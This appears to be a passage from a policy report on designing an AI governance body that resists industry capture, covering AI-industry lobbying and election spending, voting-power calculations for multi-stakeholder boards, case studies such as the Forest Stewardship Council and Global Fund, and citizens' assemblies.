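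Once the body starts studying a subject, it needs information that only developers have. Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies said little about their training data. Companies could also answer official questions slowly or incompletely while publicising helpful uses of their products. If a developer runs 20 safety tests and reports only the 15 that its model passed, the report is misleading even though every number in it is true. The body should agree on the list of tests before anyone runs them, and keep a public record of requests that a developer refused or answered late.

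Companies may also prefer to argue about technical details, where they have the advantage. The same former staffer compared debating them on those details to challenging the military on its own statistics. Technical questions matter, as the earlier example of 100 or 1,000 test attempts showed. But whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends partly on who would be harmed, and people without technical training can help decide that.

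### Once there is a draft

Lobbyists usually want changes to particular words. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that during negotiations on the EU's AI Act, companies pushed for a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Either change could have weakened the law without altering its stated aims. Some companies that support regulation in public oppose it in private, so a governance body should publish each draft and the changes each party requested.

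Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and had 77% of the registered meetings on AI with senior members of the European Commission, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. Some of the companies involved may have been customers of AI developers, with different interests from the developers, but civil society still had far less access.

Spending has risen quickly since then. The watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Older technology companies spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).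 digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI.

These totals show how much effort the companies put into lobbying, but not what they asked for. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Adding Anthropic's spending to Nvidia's gives the size of the industry's presence in Washington, but the two may have lobbied against each other on some bills.

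A company that hires former officials gains people who know how a rule came about and whom to call about it. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had criticised technology companies, took a stake in Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act that would have covered the company. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI, though the hire may not have been the reason.

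Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of people moving between government and industry, six of them in the US. In four of the ten, officials still owned part of a company while in office. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much this route mattered in early 2024, but several expected it to grow once rules were in force, because companies that must follow the first rules will value the people who wrote them. An official who expects a job at one of these companies may become more accommodating long before receiving an offer. Tracking only those who leave would miss this, so a governance body should also check whether members who later joined a company had voted differently from their colleagues.

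Companies sometimes pay for technical jobs inside government too. A former staffer said that technical expertise in congressional offices makes the most extreme regulation less likely. That could be because experts spot unworkable rules or because they share the industry's assumptions. A body that lets companies pay its experts will struggle to tell which explanation is right.

### Spending on elections

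Election spending can influence an unelected governance body through the politicians who appoint its members, set its budget and can abolish it. In the US, much of this money goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Two networks with money from the AI industry opposed each other in the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Its large donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has had substantial support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic prohibited the use of its gifts to an associated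 nonprofit for electioneering, though its chief executive also donated $1 million.

Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million. Public First, its allies and groups that campaign against the industry's power, some of which have money from teachers' unions and technology workers, spent $44.4 million. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million, but this figure measures donations rather than spending and combines money from OpenAI, Anthropic and their allies. On any of these counts, AI companies and their backers spend much more on elections than on registered federal lobbying, so the low ranking of donations in the 2024 interviews looks out of date.

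The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

In November, Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. It entered three competitive races and lost all of them, including a Senate race in South Carolina where it spent $4.8 million. Two groups hostile to the industry targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that industry groups had done poorly while safety groups "won big", and that members of Congress would now be less afraid of the industry's money. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful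 models early in 2027, though it would still need the president's signature.

The Democrats' very large victory makes it hard to know how much the spending mattered. Of the nine Public First candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. The same network backed all nine, so party seems to explain the results better than money does. Hashim also thinks AI did not decide most people's votes.

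Election money may still do harm despite these losses. Sledge describes an approach the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024, which was to build up a large fund and punish a few opponents in the hope of deterring others. This could work even for a group that lost most of its races, because the main effect would be to keep legislators from introducing bills the group opposes. Backing a candidate who was going to win anyway may also get the donor a meeting. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and, according to Gage, plans to take part in the 2028 elections.

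### Do companies weaken rules or use them against rivals?

Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One argued that developers had not yet made their products commercially successful. That reason is weaker now, since OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center. The other said regulation hardly matters as a barrier when training a model costs a billion dollars. This is still persuasive for companies that build the most capable models, but less so for smaller companies that adapt existing ones.

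Others think safety rules are themselves the means of capture. Dickinson argues that laws written for a new technology tend to entrench the companies that already dominate it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further and argues that big business had no need to capture the rules because it originated them. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described how this might work. A large company asks the government to require practices the company already follows, which costs the company almost nothing and forces its competitors to catch up.

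Leading the Future also says that regulation entrenches incumbents. This is a reasonable position for venture capitalists, who invest in new companies, but a stranger one for the president of OpenAI, who would seem to benefit if it were true. Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when doing so serves their own interests.

Even some opponents of a central AI regulator doubt that technology companies want rules to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for such barriers in recent decades. It argues that a larger danger is pressure from established groups that AI threatens, including lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups might use safety rules to protect their own jobs if a governing body gave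 them seats to balance the developers.

The two accounts predict different behaviour, so a designer can test them on each proposed rule.

| Evidence | If companies are weakening the rule | If leading companies are using it against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that leading companies request | Exemptions for themselves, higher thresholds and later deadlines | Coverage of smaller developers, and requirements the leaders already meet |
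| Private position | They resist what they support in public | They support it in private too |
| Main opponents | The leading companies | Smaller developers and their investors |
| Effect after several years | Little change in how leading companies behave | Fewer new developers, and a larger market share for the leaders |

A company that sincerely wants safer AI could also support a strict rule in private, so the second pattern needs a further test. Suppose a rule costs the leading developer $100 million a year but excludes a rival that would have taken $300 million of its annual profit. The leader gains $200 million a year by supporting the rule. If the body redesigns the rule so that the rival can afford to comply, the leader still pays $100 million but gains no protection. A company that wanted protection should then lose interest, while one that wanted safety should still support the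 rule. The body could lower fees or offer free help with testing, but it must not let the rival skip necessary tests, because a company could then object for honest reasons.

Weakening regulation seems to be the more common aim, at least for the largest companies, but the evidence comes mostly from people outside the industry and from before strict rules existed. The industry is also divided, as the two election networks show, so a single law could contain an exemption that one developer wanted and a requirement that another wanted for its rivals. A body should therefore examine each provision separately instead of treating the whole industry as for or against regulation.

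### The knowledge that only developers have

Companies can fairly reply that a body that lacks their expertise would write bad rules. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. Companies also have selfish reasons to help, since unworkable rules would hurt their business.

Useful information and self-interested advice often come from the same person. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They had real expertise, but they mixed it with points that suited their employer. Excluding them would have meant losing that expertise, while trusting them would have let the company's preferences influence the committee.

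A body can reduce this problem by separating questions of fact from decisions. For example, it might ask a developer how long a safety test takes, what it costs and how often it gives the wrong result, and ask a rival the same questions separately. The developer's engineers could then correct technical errors in a draft, in writing and in public, but they would not choose which risks the body studied or decide how much risk was acceptable. The body would still depend on developers for facts that no rival or outside tester could check.

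## Allocating seats and votes

When a regulator deals with the same company for years, they can learn to cooperate, but the company also gets more chances to win the regulator over. Ayres and Braithwaite first published a remedy, "tripartism", in 1991 and developed it in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A public-interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation, joins the regulator and the company as a third party. The group receives all the information the regulator has, sits in on its negotiations with the company, and has the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

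### Why a third party makes capture more expensive

The argument builds on a game about air pollution that the political scientist John Scholz devised. Each year, a company either cooperates by finding effective ways to cut its emissions, or evades the rules. The regulator either overlooks minor breaches or enforces every rule strictly.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | Company pays $2 million; 100 tons removed | Company pays $4 million; 125 tons removed |
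| Company evades | Company pays $1 million; 50 tons removed | Company pays $3 million; 75 tons removed |

If the company and the regulator played only once, the company would do better by evading and the regulator by being strict, whatever the other did. Both would end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But they play every year, so the regulator can be flexible until the company evades, and then strict until the company stops. A company that keeps evading saves $1 million in the first year and loses $1 million in every later year, so it should cooperate if it expects to stay in business.

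Capture removes this threat. Suppose lobbying leads the regulator to give some weight to the company's costs, and each ton removed is worth $40,000. Being strict with an evading company removes another 25 tons, worth $1 million, but costs the company another $2 million. A regulator that gives the company's costs more than a third of the total weight will stop punishing evasion. The company can then evade every year, paying $1 million instead of $2 million. Ayres and Braithwaite think this kind of influence is useful, however, when it persuades a regulator not to be strict with a company that is already cooperating.

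Suppose capture is worth $1 million a year to a company. If winning over the regulator costs $300,000 a year, the company gains $700,000. But if three public-interest groups can also sue, the company has to win them over too, which raises the cost to $1.2 million, more than capture is worth. Some activists will not sell out at any price, and just one of them can make the money spent on everyone else useless.

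Companies could buy off the groups too. The simplest version of tripartism has only one group, so the company could win over both the group and the regulator for $600,000 and still gain $400,000. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore keep the group's seat open to challengers, an idea they call "contestable guardianship". If the group's leaders sell out, its members can replace them or start a rival group that competes for the seat. The company would then have to win over each new challenger. Ordinary members need to see what their leaders agreed to, so tripartism gives them the regulator's information as well.

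This reply is only partly convincing. It assumes that challengers exist and have the means to take over, but few organisations have the staff to judge a frontier developer's test results. Competition also does little good if every challenger relies on the same funder. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that it does not take the "subtle and multifarious influences" of interest groups seriously enough. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical.

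A group might also be too hostile. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states and found it less effective where workers filed more complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. They also argue that groups shut out of negotiations tend to pursue symbolic victories because they cannot get anything else, and cannot tell which companies are cheating because they lack inside information.

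Tripartism was meant for enforcing existing rules, and according to the original proposal, writing new ones would need wider participation. If the other groups are captured, an honest group can still go to court under tripartism without anyone's permission, whereas on a governing board the others can outvote it. A charter could therefore let each stakeholder group order an independent test or refer a decision to a court, however few votes it has.

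### Seats are not the same as power

On a board that votes, a group's power depends on how often its votes change the result. The Banzhaf index measures this. The calculation starts with a list of every combination of groups that has enough votes to win. A group is critical to a combination if the others would lose without it. The group's index is the number of combinations it is critical to, divided by the total of these numbers for all groups.

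Suppose a board has 15 seats: five for industry, four for government, three for civil society and three for the public, possibly filled by lottery. Assume the members of each group always vote together. The table shows every combination of groups that can pass a decision requiring a simple majority (8 votes) or two-thirds of the seats (10 votes).

| Groups voting yes | Votes | Critical groups if 8 votes are needed | Critical groups if 10 votes are needed |
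|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, government | 9 | Both | Not enough votes |
| Industry, civil society | 8 | Both | Not enough votes |
| Industry, public | 8 | Both | Not enough votes |
| Industry, government, civil society | 12 | Industry | All three |
| Industry, government, public | 12 | Industry | All three |
| Industry, civil society, public | 11 | Industry | All three |
| Government, civil society, public | 10 | All three | All three |
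| All four groups | 15 | None | None |

If decisions need a majority of 8 votes, industry is critical six times and each other group twice, so industry has half the voting power (6/12) with a third of the seats. If decisions need 10 votes, each group is critical three times, so all four have equal power.

Now suppose industry wins civil society's support and the two always vote together. Under a simple majority, their 8 votes are enough to decide everything. If decisions need 10 votes, they also need either government or the public. The alliance is critical to all three winning combinations, while government and the public are critical to one each, so the alliance has 60% of the power. It can also block any decision, because government and the public have only 7 votes between them.

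The index treats every combination of groups as equally likely, although a government that wants a strong AI industry may side with developers more often than with campaigners. It also makes an even bigger assumption, that the members of each group vote as a bloc. When decisions need 10 votes, the blocking minority (the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision) is six, and industry has five. If members vote as individuals, industry can block a decision when just one of the other ten members sides with it or misses the meeting. Under a simple majority, it would need to win over three.

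If one seat moved from industry to civil society, industry would need two other members to join it to block a decision that requires 10 votes. All four groups would still have equal power if each voted as a bloc. But if the board decided some matters by simple majority, the public's three seats would have no power under bloc voting. Industry, government and civil society would have four votes each, so any two of them could reach the required 8, while the public and one other group would have only 7. Banzhaf found the same problem on a county board in New York in the 1960s, where one town's 21 votes out of 115 could never change a result. Designers should calculate the index for every voting rule in the charter, with and without the alliances they fear.

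### Chambers in the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council avoids some of these problems by weighting votes. Each member belongs to an environmental, social or economic chamber, and each chamber holds a third of the total vote. Within each chamber, members from the global North hold half the vote and members from the global South hold the other half. Within each half, organisations hold 90% of the vote and individuals 10%. Companies cannot increase their chamber's weight by bringing in more companies, because all the chamber's members share the same third.

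The rules that FSC (2025) used for its latest general assembly require a double majority, meaning a majority in each group as well as overall:

- Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must take part.
- More than half of the votes in each chamber must be in favour.
- Two-thirds of all votes must be in favour.

Abstentions count towards the first requirement but not the other two.

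If every member votes, a motion with 60% support in each chamber fails because it falls short of two-thirds overall. If only 51% of the economic chamber supports a motion, support in the other two must average 74.5% for it to pass. Half of the economic chamber can block any motion with a sixth of the total vote, and the chamber's northern members hold exactly half of its votes. Members can also block a decision by staying away, since every chamber needs a quorum. FSC can extend the voting period, but this would not end a deliberate boycott.

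This system relies on members being in the right chamber. Timber companies would gain more from having a charity that depends on them in the social chamber than from having another company in the economic one. FSC asks non-profit applicants about their funding and companies about their parent firms. In 2025 its members also passed a motion on criteria for assigning new members to chambers. An AI body would need similar checks, because many AI research organisations receive money from developers or their investors.

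Adding a new group is difficult because the existing ones have to agree. One of the 2025 motions would have created a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed an exception so that members could submit this motion during the assembly, when the rules allowed no other new motions. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists the 16 of 42 motions that passed, and the fourth chamber is not among them. If four chambers had equal votes, each existing chamber's share would fall from 33.3% to 25%, so members had a selfish reason to oppose the change whatever its merits. An AI body's charter could set a date for reviewing which groups have seats, and assign the review to people who do not hold one.

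### Two voting groups at the Global Fund

The Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has to balance the people who provide money with those who use it. Its bylaws give the board 20 voting members in two groups of ten (Global Fund, 2022). One group has eight donors, a company representative and a private foundation. The other has seven representatives of developing countries and three from non-governmental organisations, one of whom speaks for people living with the diseases. By one count, only about 13% of multi-stakeholder initiatives give affected people a seat.

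The board tries to reach consensus, but any voting member can call for a vote if that fails. A motion then needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. When everyone attends, that is seven votes per group, so four members of one group can block a motion that the other 16 members support. Companies have one seat, in the donor group, and need three other donor members to block a motion.

Attendance also affects how many votes a motion needs. The board can meet with only six members from each group, provided the chair or vice-chair attends. A motion could then pass with four votes from each group, or 8 votes out of 20.

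However much donors give, they do not get more votes than the countries and NGOs that run the programmes. In one of the Fund's *Board Decisions*, from 2017, the board asked the donors to devise a process for admitting new governments that gave above a set amount in two consecutive funding rounds, each of which would join an existing donor constituency. Donors cannot buy a majority under this arrangement, but they can still threaten to give less, and the countries and NGOs have no equivalent threat.

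The bylaws also have a weakness that would matter more for AI. Between meetings, the chair and vice-chair can take urgent decisions together, and if they disagree, the chair decides. The two posts alternate between the voting groups every three years, and the chair must tell the board about the decision at once and explain the urgency. But telling the board would do little good if a captured chair had already let a developer release a dangerous model. It would be safer to require both officers to agree and to specify in advance what happens if they do not.

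Protections like these can disappear while lawyers and staff draft the detailed rules. The Global Community Engagement and Resilience Fund (GCERF), which finances local work against violent extremism, originally planned to require majorities in two similar groups when its board could not reach consensus. GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015) shows that its secretariat then proposed a simple majority of members present, at least initially, "for the sake of simplicity". The founders of an AI body should put the voting rule in the charter and require a double majority to change it.

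An AI body could copy the Global Fund by putting developers, investors and the governments of countries with large AI industries in one group, and everyone else in the other. If developers had no more than three of the ten seats in their group, they could not block a decision alone when everyone attended. But they would easily find allies among their own investors, who would be in the same group.

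### Founders who gave themselves permanent seats

The NETmundial Initiative shows how founders can lose support by reserving seats for themselves. In April 2014, governments, companies, campaigners and engineers met in São Paulo and agreed on principles for running the internet. On 6 November, ICANN (which coordinates internet domain names), the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee and the World Economic Forum launched the initiative to put those principles into practice. They planned a 25-member council with a permanent seat for each founder, and offered permanent seats to the Internet Governance Forum and a group of technical organisations. Critics compared the plan to the UN Security Council.

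Ten days later, the Internet Society (2014), one of the technical organisations, refused to join or endorse the council. It doubted that the founders had set up the initiative in an open, accountable or bottom-up way. The Internet Governance Forum's advisory group was split over whether to accept its seat. On 1 December the founders gave up their claim to permanent seats. The Register's *ICANN and co U-turn on permanent seats for 'net 'UN Security Council'* (2014) reported that only 17 people had applied to join the council by then.

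Applications later recovered, and NETmundial Initiative (2015) reported 46 nominations for 20 seats. The three founders still took a seat each on the first council, which had an 18-month term. The two seats they had set aside for the technical organisations and the forum stayed empty. The council's mandate and the founders' support were due to expire on 30 June 2016. ICANN and the World Economic Forum withdrew, the planned elections never took place, and the initiative closed that summer.

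The row over seats was only one reason the NETmundial Initiative failed. CircleID's *Moving Forward NETmundial 5 Plus Focus on Principles and Roadmap* (2016) argued that the initiative was no longer urgently needed as a fallback, because UN member states had since endorsed multi-stakeholder governance of the internet. The Internet Society also rejected the idea of a single global platform for internet issues. But the founders' request for permanent seats did a lot of damage for very little benefit, because the council had almost no power and could not even intervene in the projects on its own platform.

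Developers or governments that pay to set up an AI body will probably want seats on it. These founders may need seats at first, since somebody has to hire staff and call the first meeting. A charter could give them seats that expire after 18 months, then let them compete for ordinary seats.

### Who picks the civil society members

The founders of NETmundial also caused a dispute over the five council seats meant for civil society. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group, the founders wanted to choose some of these members themselves, and the World Economic Forum hoped to reward NGOs it already worked with. The research group also noticed that campaigners who favoured joining tended to be those likely to get seats. The founders could therefore use the prospect of a seat to make critics friendlier without paying them.

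A coordinator for the civil society coalitions replied that the criticism was out of date because they had already negotiated a better procedure. *CSCG Letter to Transitional Council re NETMundial Initiative* (Peter, 2014) describes the procedure. A committee of the coalitions would assess the candidates and recommend one for each region of the world, with reasons. If the founders disagreed, the two sides would meet to seek a rough consensus and might invite dissenting campaigners. The letter also said that paying for the initiative did not justify permanent seats. One coalition, Just Net, still refused to take part.

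This was better than letting the founders choose, but it gave a lot of power to the coalitions on the committee. Similarly, each group at the Global Fund decides how to choose its representatives, and the board may set minimum standards. Neither arrangement settles which organisations belong to a group, so an established coalition could keep choosing its friends, as the founders would have.

Contestable guardianship suggests a way to limit this. An AI body could let any organisation that meets published rules on funding and independence help choose the civil society members, without a coalition's invitation. It could publish every member's votes, so rivals could campaign against a member who kept siding with developers. Developers should have no say in who wins, but they could report a candidate's undisclosed conflict of interest to an independent official.

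In an open election, a developer could fund dozens of small organisations to vote for its preferred candidate. The body should therefore count organisations with the same main funder as one voter. This would also stop a large foundation from choosing the members who are supposed to represent the public.

### Terms and alternates

Long terms let members learn the subject, but they also give companies more time to befriend them. Ayres and Braithwaite describe the same trade-off for inspectors. A study of 96 Australian regulators found more cooperation where the same inspectors regularly dealt with the same companies. Repeated contact also makes corruption easier, because each side has time to find out whether the other can keep a secret. Enforcement agencies therefore often rotate their staff, even though this reduces cooperation somewhat.

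Term limits hurt some groups more than others. A developer can replace a departing member with another employee supported by the same lawyers and engineers, while a small NGO may lose the only person who understood the subject. One compromise is a single six-year term, with one of the three civil society seats falling vacant every two years. Members could not be reappointed, so they would not have to please anyone to keep their seats, and each newcomer would join two experienced colleagues. A party that placed an ally in every vacancy would still need two years after the first one to gain a majority of the three seats. The Global Fund's standard term is only two years, which makes it easier to remove a bad member but leaves members less time to learn.

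Alternates, who attend when a member cannot, protect a group from losing votes through illness or travel costs. The Global Fund lets each voting member appoint one. FSC instead lets one member cast proxy votes for up to five organisations and any number of individuals, including those in other chambers. This helps people who cannot attend, but a company could cast votes on behalf of environmental groups. An AI body would do better with named alternates from the same stakeholder group, who follow the same conflict-of-interest rules and read the same confidential documents as the members they replace.

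### What a veto costs

Giving every group a veto blocks many sound proposals, as the earlier example of seven groups showed, but it also stops unsound ones. To compare it with the other voting rules, suppose each group on the original 15-seat board judges proposals independently, approving 90% of sound ones and 20% of unsound ones. The table shows how often proposals pass both when every group votes on the merits and when industry always votes for its own interests.

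| Rule | Sound proposal, judged on its merits | Sound proposal that industry always opposes | Unsound proposal that industry always supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 votes | 97% | 73% | 49% |
| 10 of 15 votes | 95% | 73% | 10% |
| Every group must agree | 66% | 0% | 0.8% |

Raising the requirement from 8 votes to 10 cuts the success rate of industry's unsound proposals from 49% to 10% and hardly affects sound ones. Giving every group a veto stops nearly all the remaining unsound proposals, but it also blocks a third of the sound ones and lets industry stop any rule it dislikes. Real groups will not judge independently, since they read the same evidence and lobby each other, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. The advantage of requiring 10 votes depends on the groups voting as blocs, because otherwise industry needs to persuade only one outside member to block a decision.

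A body can avoid some deadlocks by using different rules for different decisions. The Global Fund sometimes approves motions without a vote unless enough members object. Four objections from one voting group normally stop a motion, but stopping a motion to refuse funding takes four objections from each group. This makes it easier to refuse funding than to approve it when the groups disagree.

For AI, a similar rule could make it easier to pause a release than to approve one. Releasing a model might need 10 votes, while a majority of the members in any two groups could impose a 30-day pause. Two civil society members and two members of the public could then pause a release. If a six-month delay costs a developer $5 billion, a 30-day pause would cost it over $800 million, so a rival would have a strong reason to win over those four people. The pause should therefore end automatically unless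 10 members vote to extend it, and nobody should be able to impose another without new evidence.

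## Giving the public a say that changes decisions

On the 15-seat board in the earlier examples, the public has three seats. If a lottery filled them, there would be a 51% chance that none of the three members held a view shared by 20% of the population. Three people can vote on the public's behalf, but they can't show a governance body the range of public opinion. Polls can do that cheaply, by asking many people for quick answers. In a citizens' assembly, which takes longer, ordinary people chosen by lottery hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

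### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

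The institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults at the same time. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% thought superhuman AI should either be proven safe first or never be developed, including 30% who thought it should never be developed. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because although 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible" in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), about 11% more would leave it to normal business processes, and Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous.

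More recent polls, including some by organisations outside the campaign, found similar views. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of 2,140 adults, including a majority of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly in the US. In a new Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

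The public is less sure who should oversee AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Labow reported that 39% trusted neither political party to handle AI well. In the 2025 poll, international scientific organisations were the most popular choice to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI.

Polls can't settle the details, partly because the answers depend on the options. In the 2025 poll, 64% supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, only 30% chose to stop until the systems could be evaluated for safety, and 47% chose to slow down. Some people also support contradictory proposals. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was even more popular, so some of them must have supported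 both. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, concludes that polls only broadly indicate what the public would think of a particular proposal.

Adults who knew the least about what AI can do were the most likely to want technology companies in charge. This doesn't prove that learning about AI makes people trust companies less, because the groups also differed in education. An assembly can test this by asking people who should be in charge, giving them evidence about AI, and then asking them again.

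### From the question to the vote

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* divides organisers' work into stages before, during and after the meetings. A developer can most easily influence the first stage, because the assembly has no members yet who could object.

Organisers start by writing the question. If they ask how quickly developers should release superintelligent systems, members can't easily answer that nobody should build them. A broad question, such as how society should govern AI, leaves every answer open but produces a long list of recommendations the decision-maker can pick from. A narrow question, such as whether to allow the release of a model that gives dangerous help in 1% of test attempts, produces an answer someone can act on. But it also gives more power to whoever wrote it. Organisers could limit that power by having opposing groups agree on the wording and letting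 members add a question of their own.

After the lottery, members hear evidence. Most know little about the subject at first, so whoever picks the speakers can influence them a good deal. A panel of people who disagree with each other could choose the speakers and check the briefing papers, and members could call witnesses themselves. This would be better than giving every interested organisation equal time, because five developers could send five experts who all made the same argument.

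Members then discuss the evidence, usually in small groups with a facilitator, and vote. Confident speakers can dominate these groups, and a facilitator who hopes for more work from the organisers may steer members away from conclusions the organisers would dislike. A secret ballot makes it easier for members to vote against the rest of their group. Publishing the vote count for each recommendation, with a statement from the minority, stops the organisers from presenting a narrow result as a consensus.

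All this takes months, so an assembly can't decide whether a developer should release a particular model next week. But it could set limits in advance that officials would have to follow in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they did.

### Who the lottery leaves out

Suppose organisers draw 100 members at random and everyone they invite agrees to serve. A view held by 20% of people would get 20 seats on average. The chance that it gets exactly k seats is C(100, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 100. Adding this up for every k from 0 to 9 gives the chance of fewer than 10 seats, which is 0.2%, or about 1 in 430. The chance of getting less than a tenth of the seats is higher in smaller assemblies, at 2.8% with 40 members and 11% with 24.

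Most people who are invited decline, and this skews the pool of volunteers far more than chance does. Suppose 20% of the population thinks official consultations are a waste of time, and 2% of them accept an invitation, compared with 5% of everyone else. Of every 1,000 invitations, 200 go to people with this view, of whom 4 accept, and 800 go to others, of whom 40 accept. Only 9% of the volunteers then hold the view.

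The usual remedy is stratified selection. Organisers sort volunteers into groups, for example by age or region, and draw from each group in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose half the population lives in cities, where 5% hold the view, and half lives elsewhere, where 35% do. Organisers would then draw half the participants from cities and half from elsewhere.

| How organisers fill 100 seats | Average seats for the 20% view | Chance of fewer than 10 seats |
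|---|---|---|
| Simple lottery, everyone accepts | 20 | 0.2% |
| Stratified by where people live, everyone accepts | 20 | 0.1% |
| Simple lottery, people with the view accept less often | 9.1 | 57% |
| Stratified by where people live, people with the view accept less often | 9.9 | 46% |
| Stratified by the view itself | 20 | 0% |

When people who hold a particular view tend to decline invitations to an assembly, stratifying by where people live hardly helps, because the volunteers from outside the cities are less likely than their neighbours to hold it. Organisers of an assembly on AI should therefore ask volunteers about their attitudes, such as how far they trust technology companies, as well as their age and address. They should then select members so that the mix of answers matches a good survey of the population. Some volunteers may lie to improve their chances of selection, so it helps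 not to announce which attitudes count.

Someone also has to check that members were chosen by lottery. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discovered that a recruiter had filled seven places through friends and family, though these members joined after the assembly had finished its work on abortion.

### Ireland and France

Before an assembly meets, the decision-maker should say what it will do with the result. Assemblies in Ireland and France show why this matters.

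Since 1983, a clause in Ireland's constitution had ruled out abortion in almost all cases. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, with a judge as chair, and asked it to consider the clause among other subjects. Parliament resolved that a committee would examine the assembly's report and that the government would respond to each recommendation, with a timetable for any referendum it accepted. After five weekends of meetings, 87% of members voted against keeping the clause in full, and 64% thought abortion should be available for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. The committee recommended repeal, and 66.4% of voters approved it in May 2018.

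France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had a much broader question. In 2019 the government asked 150 citizens how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Macron promised to pass their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to turn them directly into regulations. The members made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three and promised to take up the rest, but ministers and parliament weakened many of them. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. A promised referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. In February 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how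 it had treated their proposals, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to the target.

The political theorist Landemore cites both assemblies in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* as evidence that the method works. Both produced clear recommendations, but the recommendations fared differently afterwards. Ireland's assembly had recommended one main change, which by law only voters could make, so ministers had little chance to weaken it. In France, each measure had its own opponents, who could lobby against it separately, and Macron's promise did not legally bind him or parliament.

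Politics also played a part. Many Irish politicians wanted help with a decision they had avoided for years, while the French government would have had to confront several large industries. The Irish procedure does not guarantee success either. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes that had begun with another citizens' assembly and that the government had reworded.

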